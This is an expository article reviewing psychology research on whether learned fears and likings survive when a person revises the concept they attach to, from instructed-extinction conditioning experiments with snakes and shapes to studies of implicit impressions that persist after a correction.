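# Whether Fear and Liking Survive When the Concept They Attach To Is Revised

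## What it means for a value to survive a change of concept

People learn to fear, avoid, like and seek things, and much of what they learn attaches to categories such as snakes, strangers or a kind of food. Their categories change. A person may find out that a thing belongs to a different category, that a whole category is less dangerous than it seemed, that a familiar thing has another name, or that a concept does not refer to anything. Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied what happens to the feeling after such a change, though rarely as a single question. Here, "value" means any learned tendency to fear, avoid, like or seek something, whether it appears in feelings, bodily responses or choices. "Concept revision" means any change in what a person takes a thing or a category to be.

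Suppose a woman who fears snakes lifts a log in her garden and finds a long brown animal under it. A neighbour tells her it is a slow worm. According to the Natural History Museum in London, the slow worm is a legless lizard, the only one native to Britain. It can blink, which snakes cannot do because they have no eyelids, and it is safe to handle gently. The woman sees the animal blink and accepts the correction, but she may still not want to touch it.

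Many people have reacted to slow worms, which are legless lizards, as if they were snakes, and BBC Countryfile Magazine traces the animal's historic persecution to this resemblance. In *Human Attitude toward Reptiles*, Janovcová, Rádlová and colleagues (2019) asked Czech respondents to rate photographs of reptiles for fear, disgust and beauty, using two sets of 127 pictures. The ratings followed body shape. Legless lizards were grouped with the snakes, and lizards with long bodies and tiny legs fell between the snakes and the other lizards. Respondents found the legless lizards less frightening than many snakes, but placed them among the most disgusting animals in the snake-like group. The study did not test how viewers react after learning the right classification, but it suggests that much of the reaction depends on the animal's appearance, which stays the same when the classification is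 corrected.

### Four kinds of revision

Reclassification moves a thing from one category to another. When the woman learns that the animal under the log is a lizard rather than a snake, her opinion of snakes stays the same. Her fear survives if she still fears this animal. Whether that is a mistake depends on why she feared it. If she feared it only because a snake might be venomous, she no longer has a reason to fear it, and continuing to do so is a mistake by her own standards. If she dislikes the way it moves, her reason still holds. Some caution also makes sense if she doubts she could tell the two animals apart next time. As Janovcová and colleagues point out, fearing a harmless look-alike is better for survival than underestimating a real threat.

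A person can also learn that a category is harmless without reclassifying any of its members. Suppose the woman had always known the animal was a slow worm but believed slow worms were venomous. When she learns otherwise, she revises her belief about every slow worm, including those she has never met. Her fear survives if she still fears the whole kind, which is a mistake if danger was her only reason. But she can fully accept the correction and still find slow worms disgusting, because a harmless animal can be unpleasant to touch.

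Relabelling changes only the name. Slow worms are also called blindworms and deaf adders, and a person who learns that the deaf adder in her garden is "properly" a slow worm may have learned a word and nothing about the animal. In that case, it is reasonable for her fear to survive. But someone who hears "adder" is likely to infer that the animal is venomous, so the new name may also correct a false belief. An experiment on names has to separate the effect of changing the word from the effect of correcting the belief.

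Sometimes a revision splits one concept into several. The woman may have used "snake" for any long reptile without legs. Zoologists divide such animals into snakes, legless lizards and worm lizards. They also place snakes on a branch within the lizards, so the contrast that reassured her ("a lizard, not a snake") belongs more to everyday speech than to taxonomy. Once her concept splits, she could extend her fear to all the groups or keep it for the venomous species, and her old concept doesn't determine which she should do.

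A concept may turn out to refer to nothing. If someone fears an animal as an omen of a death in the family and then stops believing in omens, the fear loses its object. It can survive only as unease at the sight of the animal. Researchers in artificial intelligence call a similar problem an ontological crisis, in which an agent's goals use terms that its new description of the world doesn't contain.

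### How a fear forms and fades

Most of the controlled evidence comes from experiments that create a small, new fear in the laboratory. In conditioning, experimenters repeatedly pair a neutral signal, such as a picture or a tone, with an unpleasant outcome, such as an electric shock or a loud noise. After enough pairings, the signal produces a reaction by itself, and psychologists call it a conditioned stimulus. *Instructed Extinction in Human Fear Conditioning* (Luck and Lipp, 2016) describes a design with two signals, only one of which is paired with shocks. Comparing a person's reactions to the two signals separates what the person has learned from the general jumpiness that shocks cause.

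In the garden, the sight of a snake would be the signal and a bite the outcome. But many people who fear snakes have never been bitten, and Luck and Lipp note that people can also learn fear by watching someone else show it or by hearing that a thing is dangerous. Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann (2019), in *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, cite research in which only 18 to 57.5 percent of people with a specific phobia could recall a direct conditioning event as its cause. Frynta, Janovcová and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Some Snakes More Terrifying and What Is Behind the Fear?*, start from the view that fear of snakes evolved in human ancestors, mainly in Africa. If so, part of the woman's fear may not come from her own history. Experimenters who want full control over a person's history with the signal often use circles and triangles instead of snakes.

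To reduce a conditioned fear, the experimenter presents the signal again and again without the outcome. The reaction declines, and this decline is extinction. It does not erase the earlier learning. Carpenter and colleagues explain that the signal acquires a second meaning, safety, alongside the first, and that the surroundings help determine which meaning prevails. The old fear can therefore return:

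- after time has passed (spontaneous recovery);
- in a place other than the one where extinction happened (renewal);
- after a fresh encounter with the unpleasant outcome (reinstatement).

A woman who has spent a summer among harmless slow worms in her garden might feel her old fear of them again the following spring, or on a heath far from home. A fear that seems to vanish when a concept changes should therefore be tested again at a later time and in a different place.

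### What each measure detects

No single measurement captures a value. Researchers use at least six, and each picks up something different.

| Measure | What the researcher records | What it mainly detects |
|---|---|---|
| Expectancy rating | The person's estimate of how likely the outcome is | Belief about what will happen |
| Skin conductance response | A brief rise in sweating in the seconds after the signal appears | Arousal, attention and anticipation |
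| Startle response | The strength of the blink to a sudden noise | Unpleasantness, when the signal is also arousing |
| Valence rating | The person's report of how pleasant or unpleasant the thing is | Conscious liking or disliking |
| Implicit evaluation | Speed or errors in a rapid sorting task that involves the thing | Liking or disliking, without a request for an opinion |
| Avoidance | Whether the person withdraws, or acts to prevent an encounter | The influence of the value on action |

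Skin conductance is the most common measure, but it is easy to misread. Luck and Lipp note that it shows the same pattern whether or not the coming event is unpleasant, so a sweating palm at the sight of the slow worm could mean fear or keen interest. The response also weakens as any stimulus becomes familiar. In *Don't fear 'fear conditioning'*, a guide to methods from fourteen European laboratories, Lonsdorf, Menz and colleagues (2017) warn that a decline during extinction may reflect this habituation rather than new learning about safety.

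The startle response comes closer to measuring unpleasantness. The experimenter plays a burst of noise, typically 50 milliseconds long and about as loud as a power tool, and records the activity of the muscle that closes the eyelid. The blink is stronger while a person views something unpleasant and weaker while they view something pleasant. Specialists disagree about whether the stronger blink is specific to unpleasantness. Some report it only when people await an unpleasant outcome, but others have also found it when people await outcomes that are not unpleasant.

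Avoidance matters most in daily life, but conditioning studies have seldom measured it. Lonsdorf and colleagues attribute this to ethical and methodological limits, since fears created in a laboratory are rarely strong enough to make anyone flee. Newer experiments measure avoidance by giving participants a response that prevents the threat. In *The Neural Basis of Avoidance Learning and Its Relation to Safety Processing* (2026), participants responded this way to an avoidable threat more often as the task went on.

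Whether a fear appears to have survived can depend on how it is measured. In *Measuring fear*, Constantinou, Purves and colleagues (2021) showed 73 young adults a small and a large orange circle. A shock accompanied one circle on 9 of its 12 appearances and never accompanied the other. Late in this phase, participants' expectation of a shock was 6.59 points higher for the circle paired with shocks, on a nine-point scale. Each circle then appeared 24 times without shocks. By the last third of these trials the gap had shrunk to 0.14, and participants had all but stopped expecting a shock. But when they next rated how the circles made them feel, also on nine-point scales, they still felt worse about the circle that had come with shocks, by 2.99 points. Before the experiment, their ratings of the two circles had been practically the same.

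Constantinou and colleagues did not ask about feelings between the two phases, so we can't tell how much the dislike had already faded. People who kept expecting shocks during extinction tended to report more lasting dislike (a correlation of 0.35), while skin conductance during extinction had almost no relation to it (−0.04). Some researchers take weak correlations like these as a sign that expectation and liking come from separate learning processes, while others think a single process underlies all the measures.

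### Stored value and computed value

Theories of learning can describe more precisely what might survive. A computed, or "model-based", value is one that a person works out afresh from current beliefs about what a thing will lead to. A stored, or "model-free", value attaches directly to the thing through past experience, and in the simplest theory only further experience changes it. *Models of morality* (2013) describes the model-based system as a search through a tree of possible actions and outcomes, which is flexible but takes a lot of computation. The model-free system needs little computation because it uses only what past experience has attached to a situation, and for the same reason it goes wrong when circumstances change.

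Take a laboratory version of the garden, in which a picture of the animal precedes a shock on 80 percent of its appearances. Let the shock be worth −10. The computed value of the picture is the probability of the shock times its worth:

0.8 × (−10) = −8

If the person then learns, and fully believes, that the probability has fallen to 0, the computed value immediately becomes 0 × (−10) = 0, even if the person never sees the picture again.

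A stored value follows a different rule, which goes back to the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner. *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories* (2020) uses a version of it:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each experience moves the value. While shocks follow on 80 percent of trials, the average outcome is −8, so a stored value moves towards −8 and then fluctuates around it. The two kinds of value agree until the news arrives, so measuring their size before then cannot tell them apart. With a learning rate of 0.2 and an outcome of 0, the first safe encounter changes the stored value to −8 + 0.2 × (0 + 8) = −6.4. Each later safe encounter removes another fifth of what is left.

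| Safe encounters since the news | Stored value | Computed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0 |
| 1 | −6.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −5.12 | 0 |
| 3 | −4.10 | 0 |
| 4 | −3.28 | 0 |
| 5 | −2.62 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.86 | 0 |

The stored value halves in about three encounters and never quite reaches zero. But if the woman in the garden walks away from every slow worm she sees, she has no safe experiences with them, so under this rule her value stays at −8 as long as she keeps avoiding them.

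A fear that remains after the news may be computed rather than stored. If a participant only partly believes the experimenter and still gives the shock a probability of 0.1, the computed value is −1, about what a stored value would be after nine or ten safe encounters. Expectancy ratings help tell the two apart because they show whether the participant still thinks a shock may come.

The model simplifies in two more ways. Its rule overwrites the old value, so it can describe how a fear declines but not how it returns. It also leaves out the influence that the two kinds of value have on each other. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022) had people make two-stage choices for rewards and then rate an irrelevant feature they had seen. The effect of a reward on the ratings depended on whether the person had made the right choice,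 which would not happen if the reward's value were simply stored. Knowledge may therefore change a stored value without a long series of safe encounters.

Liking works in the same two ways. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) describes how a neutral thing that accompanies a reward acquires a stored value that affects later decisions. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes the extreme case of addiction, in which a person may intensely want something they know is not worth wanting.

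### The comparison that a good test needs

To find out whether a value survives a change of concept, a researcher has to change only how the person classifies the thing, keeping the thing itself and the person's history with it the same. The scene in the garden doesn't meet these conditions, because while the neighbour was correcting her, the woman also watched the animal closely, saw somebody stay calm beside it and came to no harm. If her fear fell, any of these could have been the cause instead of the correction.

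A laboratory experiment can better isolate the effect of new information. Two groups see the same photograph paired with the same number of shocks. One group then learns that the animal is a lizard, not a snake, while the other hears an equally long and calm fact about its diet. Luck and Lipp describe a similar safeguard in existing research, where the experimenter also visits the control group, for instance to check the electrodes, but gives them no new information. They emphasize the first time the signal appears after this visit. A difference between the groups at that moment can come only from the information, whereas extinction also affects responses to later appearances.

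The category must also have predicted the shocks during learning. If shocks followed one particular photograph, whatever animal it showed, hearing that the animal is a lizard gives no reason to expect fewer shocks, and continued fear is correct. The correction is relevant to the danger only if shocks followed several snakes and no lizards.

*Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?* (2014) made the reverse comparison, between signals that had actually been paired with shocks and signals that had not, when participants knew about both from instructions. It measured separately how much fear each signal caused and how strongly participants expected a shock. Any difference between such signals shows what experience adds to belief. In the oldest line of experiments, on instructed extinction, researchers tell people that the shock will no longer come. This changes the expected outcome instead of the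 category, while the signal and its history stay the same.

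## Telling people that the shock will not come, 1937 to 1977

In 1937, the psychologists S. W. Cook and R. E. Harris tried to remove a learned fear with words alone. They paired a light with an electric shock 30 times, then told some of their participants that no more shocks would come. The light produced a much weaker skin conductance response in these participants than in those who had not been told. Luck and Lipp, who trace the history of such experiments, credit Cook and Harris with the first test of this idea.

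A year later, O. H. Mowrer reported that he could switch the response on and off by removing and reattaching the shock electrode, or by using a buzzer to mark the periods in which a shock might come. A computed value would change in this way, whereas a stored value would need new experiences to change. The early results therefore suggested that a learned fear, at least as measured by sweating, simply follows belief.

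### How instructed extinction works

Rowles, Lipp and Mallan (2012), in *On the resistance to extinction of fear conditioned to angry faces*, used what had become the standard procedure. They set the shock for each of 58 students to be unpleasant but not painful. Each student saw photographs of two faces, both angry or both happy, for six seconds at a time. A shock followed one face all eight times it appeared and never followed the other.

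The experimenter then came in and pretended to inspect the shock electrode. In the control groups, the experimenter reattached it and said that the experiment would continue. In the other groups, the experimenter left it off and said that there would be no more shocks. Each face then appeared ten more times without a shock. Afterwards, the researchers asked the students who had been told there would be no more shocks whether they had believed it, and excluded three who had not.

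The first appearance of the face after the visit tests the effect of information alone. Rowles and colleagues counted a skin conductance response only if it began one to four seconds after the face appeared, and the shock had always come at six seconds, so participants responded to the first appearance before they could find out whether the shock was gone. If the groups differ only on later appearances, the information helped people learn from experience but did not change their responses without it.

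The first trial can mislead, because a gap between the groups can open when the controls become more nervous, even if the instructed participants have not become calmer. Rowles and colleagues found that responses in the control groups jumped just after the visit, apparently because of the visit itself, and they left the first two appearances of each face out of their analysis.

Removing the electrode makes it easier to believe that the shocks are over, but it also takes away a physical reminder of them, so the effect might not come from information alone. Luck and Lipp tested this in 2015 by telling two groups that the shocks were over but removing the electrode from only one. Participants in both groups no longer responded more to the shock signal than to the safe one.

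### Hearts, fingers and the number of shocks

Many of the early experimenters did not report the first trial separately, and those who did got mixed results. In 1952, Notterman, Schoenfeld and Bersh measured heart rate instead of sweating. They played a tone 18 times and followed it with a shock six seconds later on 11 of them. Their analysis left out the first tone after the instruction that no shock would come. Over the next five tones, the instructed participants' heart rates responded much as the controls' did, and the instruction made a difference only over the last five. In 1961, Lindley and Moyer trained people to pull a finger away when they heard a tone, and found that instruction weakened this movement too.

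In 1960 R. E. Silverman questioned whether the earlier experimenters had removed a learned response at all. Shocks make people jumpy, so they may sweat at any tone, whether or not it signals a shock, an effect psychologists call sensitisation. Silverman gave one group tones and shocks that never came together. A second group received each shock half a second after the tone ended, and a third group received it six seconds after. Telling people that the shock would not come reduced sweating in the first two groups but not in the third.

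Luck and Lipp take the result with the half-second gap as confirmation that instruction can reduce a learned response. But responses also fell among people who had learned no link between tone and shock, so part of the drop was probably relief. Later experimenters avoided this problem by using the two-signal design. Silverman suspected that a six-second wait is frightening in itself and keeps the response from falling, but Notterman and colleagues had used the same wait and still found that instruction reduced the response.

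Grings and Lockhart (1963) tested whether more experience with the shock makes fear harder to reduce by instruction. Their participants saw three shapes, each followed by a shock of a different strength. One group saw each shape with its shock 3 times and the other group 12 times. Telling participants that the shock would not come reduced their response on the first trial afterward, and neither the strength of the shock nor the number of pairings changed this effect.

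With the learning rate of 0.2 from the earlier example and a shock worth −10, the stored value would be −4.88 after 3 pairings and −9.31 after 12. If the response that remained after people were told the shock would not come was produced by a stored value, the group with 12 pairings should have kept more of that response. In the same year, Wickens, Allen and Hill also found that the strength of the shock made no difference. But in their experiment, the news had no effect on the first trial and only made the response decline faster afterwards.

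Most of this evidence comes from measurements of sweating, but learned changes in pleasantness ratings and the startle response can persist after people are told that the shock will not come. *Instructed extinction differentially affects the emotional and cognitive expression* reports this for startle.

### When the shocks were very painful

Bridger and Mandel found the main exception in 1964. They showed participants two lights. One group received a very painful shock all 20 times one of the lights came on. A second group was only told that this light might bring a shock, and never received one. By the end, the two groups responded equally strongly. Bridger and Mandel then removed the electrode and announced that there would be no more shocks. The extra response to the threatened light disappeared in the group that had only been told about shocks, but remained in the group that had felt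 them.

Bridger and Mandel concluded that instruction can remove a fear created by instruction, but not one learned from direct experience. Luck and Lipp point out that this conflicts with most other experiments, in which instruction did weaken fears learned from real shocks. They suspect that the intensity of the shock explains the difference. Grings and Lockhart, like Wickens and colleagues, had let participants set the strongest shock at a level that was unpleasant but not painful. Mandel and Bridger set the level themselves, and reported that 10 percent of participants refused to go on and that many others expressed fear or anger. In their later experiments, in 1965 and 1967, participants also kept responding more to the shock signal after being told that no more shocks would come, although in 1965 the instruction did reduce the difference.

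If participants slightly doubted the announcement, a painful shock could preserve their fear without any stored value. In the earlier example, a shock worth −10 with a remaining probability of 0.1 gave a computed value of −1. If the shock were worth −50, the same probability would give −5. People who have just felt 20 painful shocks may also find the announcement harder to believe than people who have felt none.

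In 1980, Fuhrer and Baer checked for such doubt by asking participants what they expected, though their shocks were milder. Participants who no longer expected a shock still responded more to the shock signal than to the other signal for the first three trials, but not after that. They seem to have briefly feared a shock they didn't expect. But Fuhrer and Baer had no control group, because they told every participant that no more shocks would come, and the participants who still expected shocks showed no reliable difference between the signals.

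### Snakes, spiders, circles and triangles

A second exception came from a theory about phobias. People with phobias often know that their fear is excessive, and they fear snakes and heights more often than cars or electrical sockets. In 1970 and 1971, Martin Seligman proposed that evolution had prepared humans to learn some fears more readily than others. As Rowles and colleagues summarise the theory, a prepared fear forms selectively, with unpleasant outcomes only. It can form after a single experience, it resists extinction, and it is irrational, meaning that it does not diminish when people learn that the outcome will not occur. Researchers could test this last claim directly with instructed extinction.

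In 1975, Öhman, Erixon and Löfberg used pictures of snakes, houses and faces to test the effect of telling people that the shock would not come. The early response to snakes persisted after the instruction. But the response to houses and faces had faded even in people who were not given the instruction, so the experiment could not show how the instruction affected an ordinary fear.

Hugdahl and Öhman designed a better comparison in *Effects of instruction on acquisition and extinction of electrodermal responses* (1977). One group saw pictures of a snake and a spider, and another saw a circle and a triangle, shapes the paper called "fear-irrelevant". Each picture appeared ten times for eight seconds, and a shock always followed one of the two. The experimenters then told half of each group that there would be no more shocks and removed their electrodes. Each picture then appeared 14 more times.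 According to the abstract, the instruction completely abolished responses to the shapes but did not affect responses to the animals.

This became the standard evidence for fears that don't change with belief, but it concerns only one part of the skin conductance response. When the signal is long, researchers can score an early response in the first few seconds and a later one closer to the time of the shock. The early response depends more on how strongly the picture catches attention, and the later one more on anticipation of the shock, although the two often rise and fall together. Luck and Lipp report both for the 1977 experiment. The table shows whether participants still responded more to the picture that had come with shocks.

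| Pictures | Instruction | Early response | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake and spider | No more shocks | Still larger | No difference |
| Snake and spider | None | Still larger | No difference |
| Circle and triangle | No more shocks | No difference | Still larger |
| Circle and triangle | None | Still larger | Still larger |

The famous contrast appeared only in the early response. The instruction had no apparent effect on the later response, which should track belief more closely. In both groups, the later response had disappeared for the animals and persisted for the shapes. These results fit the idea that a snake once paired with a shock keeps drawing attention, but they are weak evidence that people still dreaded the shock. Hugdahl and Öhman excluded anyone who admitted doubting the announcement, but did not measure how strongly the others still expected a shock.

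In 1978, Hugdahl combined this comparison with Bridger and Mandel's in one experiment. Some participants received shocks with one picture, while others only heard that shocks might follow it. All of them then learned that there would be no shocks. The early response survived in both groups for snakes and spiders and disappeared in both for circles and triangles, so the content of the picture mattered more in this experiment than whether the fear came from experience or from words.

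### Why evolution might protect a fear from belief

Öhman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, turned such findings into a theory of a "fear module", a partly independent brain system centred on the amygdala. They argue that it is far older than language and conscious thought, responds most readily to dangers that threatened early mammals, and acts before a person has fully identified what they are seeing. Since missing a real snake is more dangerous than fearing a harmless look-alike, natural selection would favour a quick response over an accurate one. Once active, the module tends to run its course whatever the person believes, a property Öhman and Mineka call encapsulation.

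They draw on a 1993 experiment by Soares and Öhman, who flashed the pictures for 30 milliseconds and covered each with a scrambled image, so that participants could not report what they had seen. Even after hearing that the shocks were over, participants responded more to the animal that had come with shocks than to the other one. They would have little chance to apply what they knew to a picture they could not identify. Still, Luck and Lipp note that the instruction reduced the response to the animals, which would not happen if encapsulation were complete.

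Graham Davey's explanation does not require a module. He found that people come to these experiments expecting unpleasant things to follow snakes and spiders, and still expect them after the experimenter says that nothing will happen. In one of his 1992 experiments, participants were told that the extinction phase would contain no unpleasant events. Their expectations and skin conductance responses still differed more between the two signals when the pictures showed feared animals. On this account, the fear does follow belief, but the instruction has not changed the belief.

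Öhman and Mineka reply with an experiment by Schell, Dawson and Marinkovic (1991), who brought participants back one or six months after conditioning and then ran a long extinction phase. Some of those who had learned to fear a snake or spider continued to respond more to it after they had stopped expecting a shock, while people who had learned to fear flowers or mushrooms did not. The response persisted only when the original shock had come half a second after the picture appeared, not eight seconds after. Participants' expectations also faded through experience, so the experiment does not show what an announcement can do.

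### Later tests of prepared fears

Five studies between 1975 and 2002 reported that fear of snakes and spiders resists instruction. But Cook, Hodes and Lang (1986) found that instruction reduced responses to snakes and spiders as well as to flowers and mushrooms. Instruction also removed other supposedly prepared fears. Mallan, Sax and Lipp (2009) conditioned white participants in Australia to fear Chinese faces, and Rowles and colleagues conditioned students to fear angry faces. In both experiments, the fear disappeared in participants who were told that the shocks were over and persisted in those who were told nothing.

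In the older experiments, one group saw only snakes and spiders and another saw only harmless pictures, so a long series of frightening animals could have made the first group more anxious in general. Luck, Patterson and Lipp (2020), in *"Prepared" fear or socio-cultural learning?*, showed each participant both kinds of picture. In their first experiment, fear of pointed guns did not resist instruction. Their second produced some inconclusive evidence that fear of snakes and spiders did. In the third, which compared guns directly with the animals, instruction reduced both fears and they found no difference between them. Since evolution cannot have prepared anyone for guns, they favour an explanation based on what people learn from their culture.

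Atlas and Phelps (2018) used a stricter test, called instructed reversal, in which the experimenter announces that the two signals have swapped roles, so that the safe one now predicts the shock. General relief cannot explain a reversal, because the response to one signal falls while the response to the other rises. Skin conductance reversed immediately, both in people who had learned with snakes and spiders and in people who had learned with other pictures. The learning rate was higher for the snakes and spiders. If the rate is 0.4 instead of 0.2, one shock worth −10 moves a stored value from 0 to −4 instead of −2. But under the same simple rule, the value would also return toward 0 faster once the shocks stopped, so a higher learning rate alone cannot explain why a fear would resist extinction.

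Part of the brain may still depend on experience. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* reports another reversal experiment, in which activity in the striatum and parts of the frontal cortex changed as soon as participants were told of the reversal. Activity in the amygdala changed only after they had experienced the new pattern of shocks. This gives some support to the idea that information does not directly reach one system in the brain, but that system did not control how much people sweated.

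The evidence that prepared fears resist even ordinary extinction, in which nobody announces that the shocks will stop, is also weaker than it once seemed. Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, reanalysed experiments with snakes and spiders and counted 11 significant results in 26 tests. The pattern suggests a real but small effect. Without the studies from Öhman's group, fear relevance accounted for about 1.2 percent of the relevant variation. Del Giudice estimates that a typical experiment, with 54 participants, would have detected an effect of this size 27 to 54 percent of the time. A reliable test would need 100 to 230 people. Del Giudice also notes that Hugdahl and Öhman never tested whether the difference between the signals during extinction was greater for animals than for shapes, because their data violated the assumptions of the test.

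The case that prepared fears persist after people are told the shock will not come is therefore weak, at least when fear is measured by skin conductance. The 1960s experiments with painful shocks remain a less settled exception.

### What the instruction changed

In all these experiments, participants were told something new about what would happen next, but those who had learned to fear a snake still believed it was a snake. The information applied to every picture, so participants could use it without thinking about what any picture showed. Someone who learns that a supposed snake is a lizard must also infer that the animal is less likely to hurt them. If the fear persists, the person may not have made that inference. Hugdahl and Öhman compared animals with shapes, but they never told participants that a pictured snake was really a slow worm.

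## Learning that an impression of a person rested on an error, 1975 to 2025

In social psychology experiments, participants form an impression of someone and then learn that the information behind it was false, or that the person belongs to a different group than they had thought. Only the participants' understanding of the person changes. The shock experiments did not include this kind of correction, so these studies come closer to the case of the woman and the slow worm, although they mostly measure liking and disliking rather than fear.

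### Invented test scores

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, an unfamiliar task that participants believed measured their sensitivity to others. The experimenter told some that they had succeeded and others that they had failed, then explained that the researchers had assigned the scores at random before the task began. Participants understood and accepted this, but when they rated their own ability and predicted how well they would do in future, their answers still leaned towards the false score.

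The first experiment involved 60 female high school students and the second 144 female undergraduates. In the second, some students only watched another student and overheard the false score and the explanation that it was false. They too kept part of their first impression of that student's ability, so the effect did not depend on a wish to think well of oneself.

Ross and colleagues suspected that people explain a result to themselves as soon as they hear it. A student who is told she is good at judging suicide notes might recall how often friends confide in her. When she finds out that the score was invented, she still has that reason to think she is perceptive. Some participants received a longer debriefing in which the experimenter also described how impressions can outlast their evidence. This generally removed their false views of themselves.

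The students in these experiments still believed that they had the ability, or lacked it, so their ratings don't show a feeling that persisted against their better judgement. To look for such a feeling, researchers needed to measure implicit evaluations.

### Two imaginary peoples

Gregg, Seibt and Banaji used such a measure in *Easier Done Than Undone* (2006). They invented two peoples, the Niffites and the Luupites, and had participants read a graphic story in which one people invaded the other's land and massacred its inhabitants. Participants then rated both peoples and took the Implicit Association Test, a speeded sorting task. In one part, Niffite names share a key with good words and Luupite names with bad words, and in another part the pairings are reversed. People who sort faster when Luupites are paired with good words have an implicit preference for Luupites.

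In the third of four experiments, 51 Yale students read the story and also practised linking each of the two peoples with good or bad traits. After they had taken both measures, the experimenter told half of them she had just discovered that a fault in the computer program had swapped the descriptions of the good and bad peoples. She asked them to repeat both measures while supposing that the descriptions had been the other way round. The other half heard only that the computer had failed to save their answers.

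Students who heard about the mix-up reversed their ratings and now reported liking the people they had disliked a few minutes earlier. On the sorting task, however, they still preferred the people the story had first presented as good. Any change in this preference was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.10).

This experiment became a standard example of an impression that persists after people reject it. But it is a weak test of what happens when a belief is corrected. The students knew that both peoples were imaginary, so there was no fact about which of them had committed the massacre, and the experimenter had asked them to suppose something rather than to believe it. Gregg and colleagues recognised that some students might have reversed their ratings just to please her.

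Their fourth experiment, with 48 students in Würzburg, gave participants a better reason to change their minds. Some read a long sequel in which the aggressors overthrew their dictators and tried to make amends, while the victims turned to terrorism. Others read only a short summary and were told to suppose it was true. Both groups reversed their ratings but not their implicit preference, which weakened only in the group given the summary. Within the fiction, the first story was still true and the reformed people had committed a massacre, so a lingering dislike of them need not be an error.

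The first two experiments make the resistance more puzzling, because they show how easily an implicit preference forms. In the second, participants learned about two other peoples, the Jebbians and the Haasians. The researchers then asked some participants to suppose that the Niffites were equivalent to one of these peoples and the Luupites to the other. This supposition gave the new names an implicit value about as strong as a full new round of learning did. Under the simple learning rule for stored values, a value should form only through experience, but here a statement about categories was enough to create one. Gregg and colleagues concluded that implicit evaluations are easier to acquire than to undo.

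### A skinhead who was a cancer patient

The psychologist Natalie Wyer ran the most direct test of reclassification in *You never get a second chance to make a first (implicit) impression* (2010). Participants formed an impression of a man after learning that he was either a skinhead or a cancer patient. Some also read about things he had done that could fit either group. Later, some of the participants who thought he was a skinhead learned that this was a mistake and that he was a cancer patient.

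Participants quickly revised their stated impressions to match the correction, but implicitly they continued to associate the man with hostility. In the second experiment, some participants could reread the descriptions of his behaviour after learning that he was a cancer patient. Only these participants changed their implicit impressions as well.

Wyer's explanation is that the label affected how people interpreted the behaviour described. A man who doesn't pay attention when someone speaks to him seems rude if he is thought to be a skinhead, but tired if he is thought to be a cancer patient. People who had read the descriptions with a skinhead in mind remembered a series of rude acts, and correcting the label did not change those memories. Similarly, a woman who mistook a slow worm for a snake might remember it as poised to strike even after she accepts that it is a lizard.

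If Wyer is right, the dislike could have survived because participants computed it from out-of-date memories rather than storing it. But the second reading also gave them more experience of the man under his new label, which could have changed a stored value. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. Wyer later gave the sample sizes of the two experiments as 20 and 17, and described both as probably underpowered.

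Wyer returned to the question in 2016 in *Easier Done than Undone… by Some of the People*, using larger samples and the Niffites and Luupites. Participants read the story of the massacre, then learned that the information was false and that the two peoples' roles were actually reversed. Half of them retook the tests immediately, while the other half first reread the story with the names exchanged. Wyer analysed data from 108 students in a laboratory and 194 paid workers online.

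The table shows the implicit preference for the people first described as good, measured as a difference in sorting time in milliseconds. A negative figure means that the preference reversed.

| Participants | After the correction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | No rereading | 135 | 40 |
| Students | Rereading | 146 | −30 |
| Online workers | No rereading | 51 | 16 |
| Online workers | Rereading | 43 | −47 |

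Rereading helped in both samples, although the evidence for its extra effect was modest (p was about 0.035 in each). It removed the students' old preference without reliably reversing it, but clearly reversed the online workers' preference.

In the rows without rereading, a statement that the roles were the wrong way round reduced the implicit preference by about 70 percent in each sample, though some preference remained in Wyer's students. Wyer did not include a group that received no correction, so practice with the sorting task may account for part of the drop, but in the Yale experiment the preference hardly changed in students who heard only about lost data. The Yale experiment, with 24 people in each group, was probably too small to detect a substantial change.

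### A burglary that was a rescue

Mann and Ferguson (2015), in *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*, did the most to overturn the view that implicit impressions resist correction. Participants read about a man who broke into his neighbours' homes, rummaged through them and damaged them, and formed a negative implicit evaluation of him. Some then learned that the houses had been on fire and that he had broken in to look for children trapped inside. Their implicit evaluation became positive, which did not happen among participants who were not told this.

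The new fact leaves every earlier detail in place. The man still forced the doors and turned the rooms upside down, but he did so as part of a rescue instead of a burglary. Participants did not have to reread the story or repeatedly see the man presented favorably to change their impression of him. If that impression had been a stored value that only further experience could change, it would not have reversed so quickly.

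The rescue also makes the man a hero, and any heroic deed might have had the same effect. Mann describes how the researchers tested this in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Some participants learned instead that the man had jumped in front of a subway train to save a baby, a deed that people in a pilot study had rated just as positively as saving children from a fire. It improved implicit evaluations much less than the fire rescue and did not reverse them. Saving the baby gave participants a reason to admire the man but no reason to think differently about the break-ins.

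Four further experiments tested how the change happens and whether it lasts. The reversal appeared only when participants had at least moderate attention to spare, which suggests that they had to work out what the new fact meant for the old ones. Mann and Ferguson also asked participants how much the new details had changed the meaning of the earlier story. Those who reported more reinterpretation had more positive implicit evaluations, even after accounting for how carefully they had thought about the information in general. In the last experiment, the new evaluations lasted at least three days.

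These self-reports are weaker evidence than the comparison with the subway rescue, since participants may have said that the story's meaning had changed because they already felt better about the man. The story also suits a reversal unusually well, because one sentence explains everything he did. Few real corrections are so complete. Emotion researchers call a deliberate change of meaning reappraisal, but these participants only learned a fact and had no instruction to change their feelings.

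### Facts that outweigh an impression

An implicit impression can also reverse when people don't reinterpret the earlier evidence. Jeremy Cone and Melissa Ferguson showed in 2015 that one extremely bad fact about a person was enough to overturn a good impression that participants had formed from many examples. The fact has to be diagnostic, meaning that people think it reveals what someone is really like. The more diagnostic participants thought it was, the more their implicit evaluation changed.

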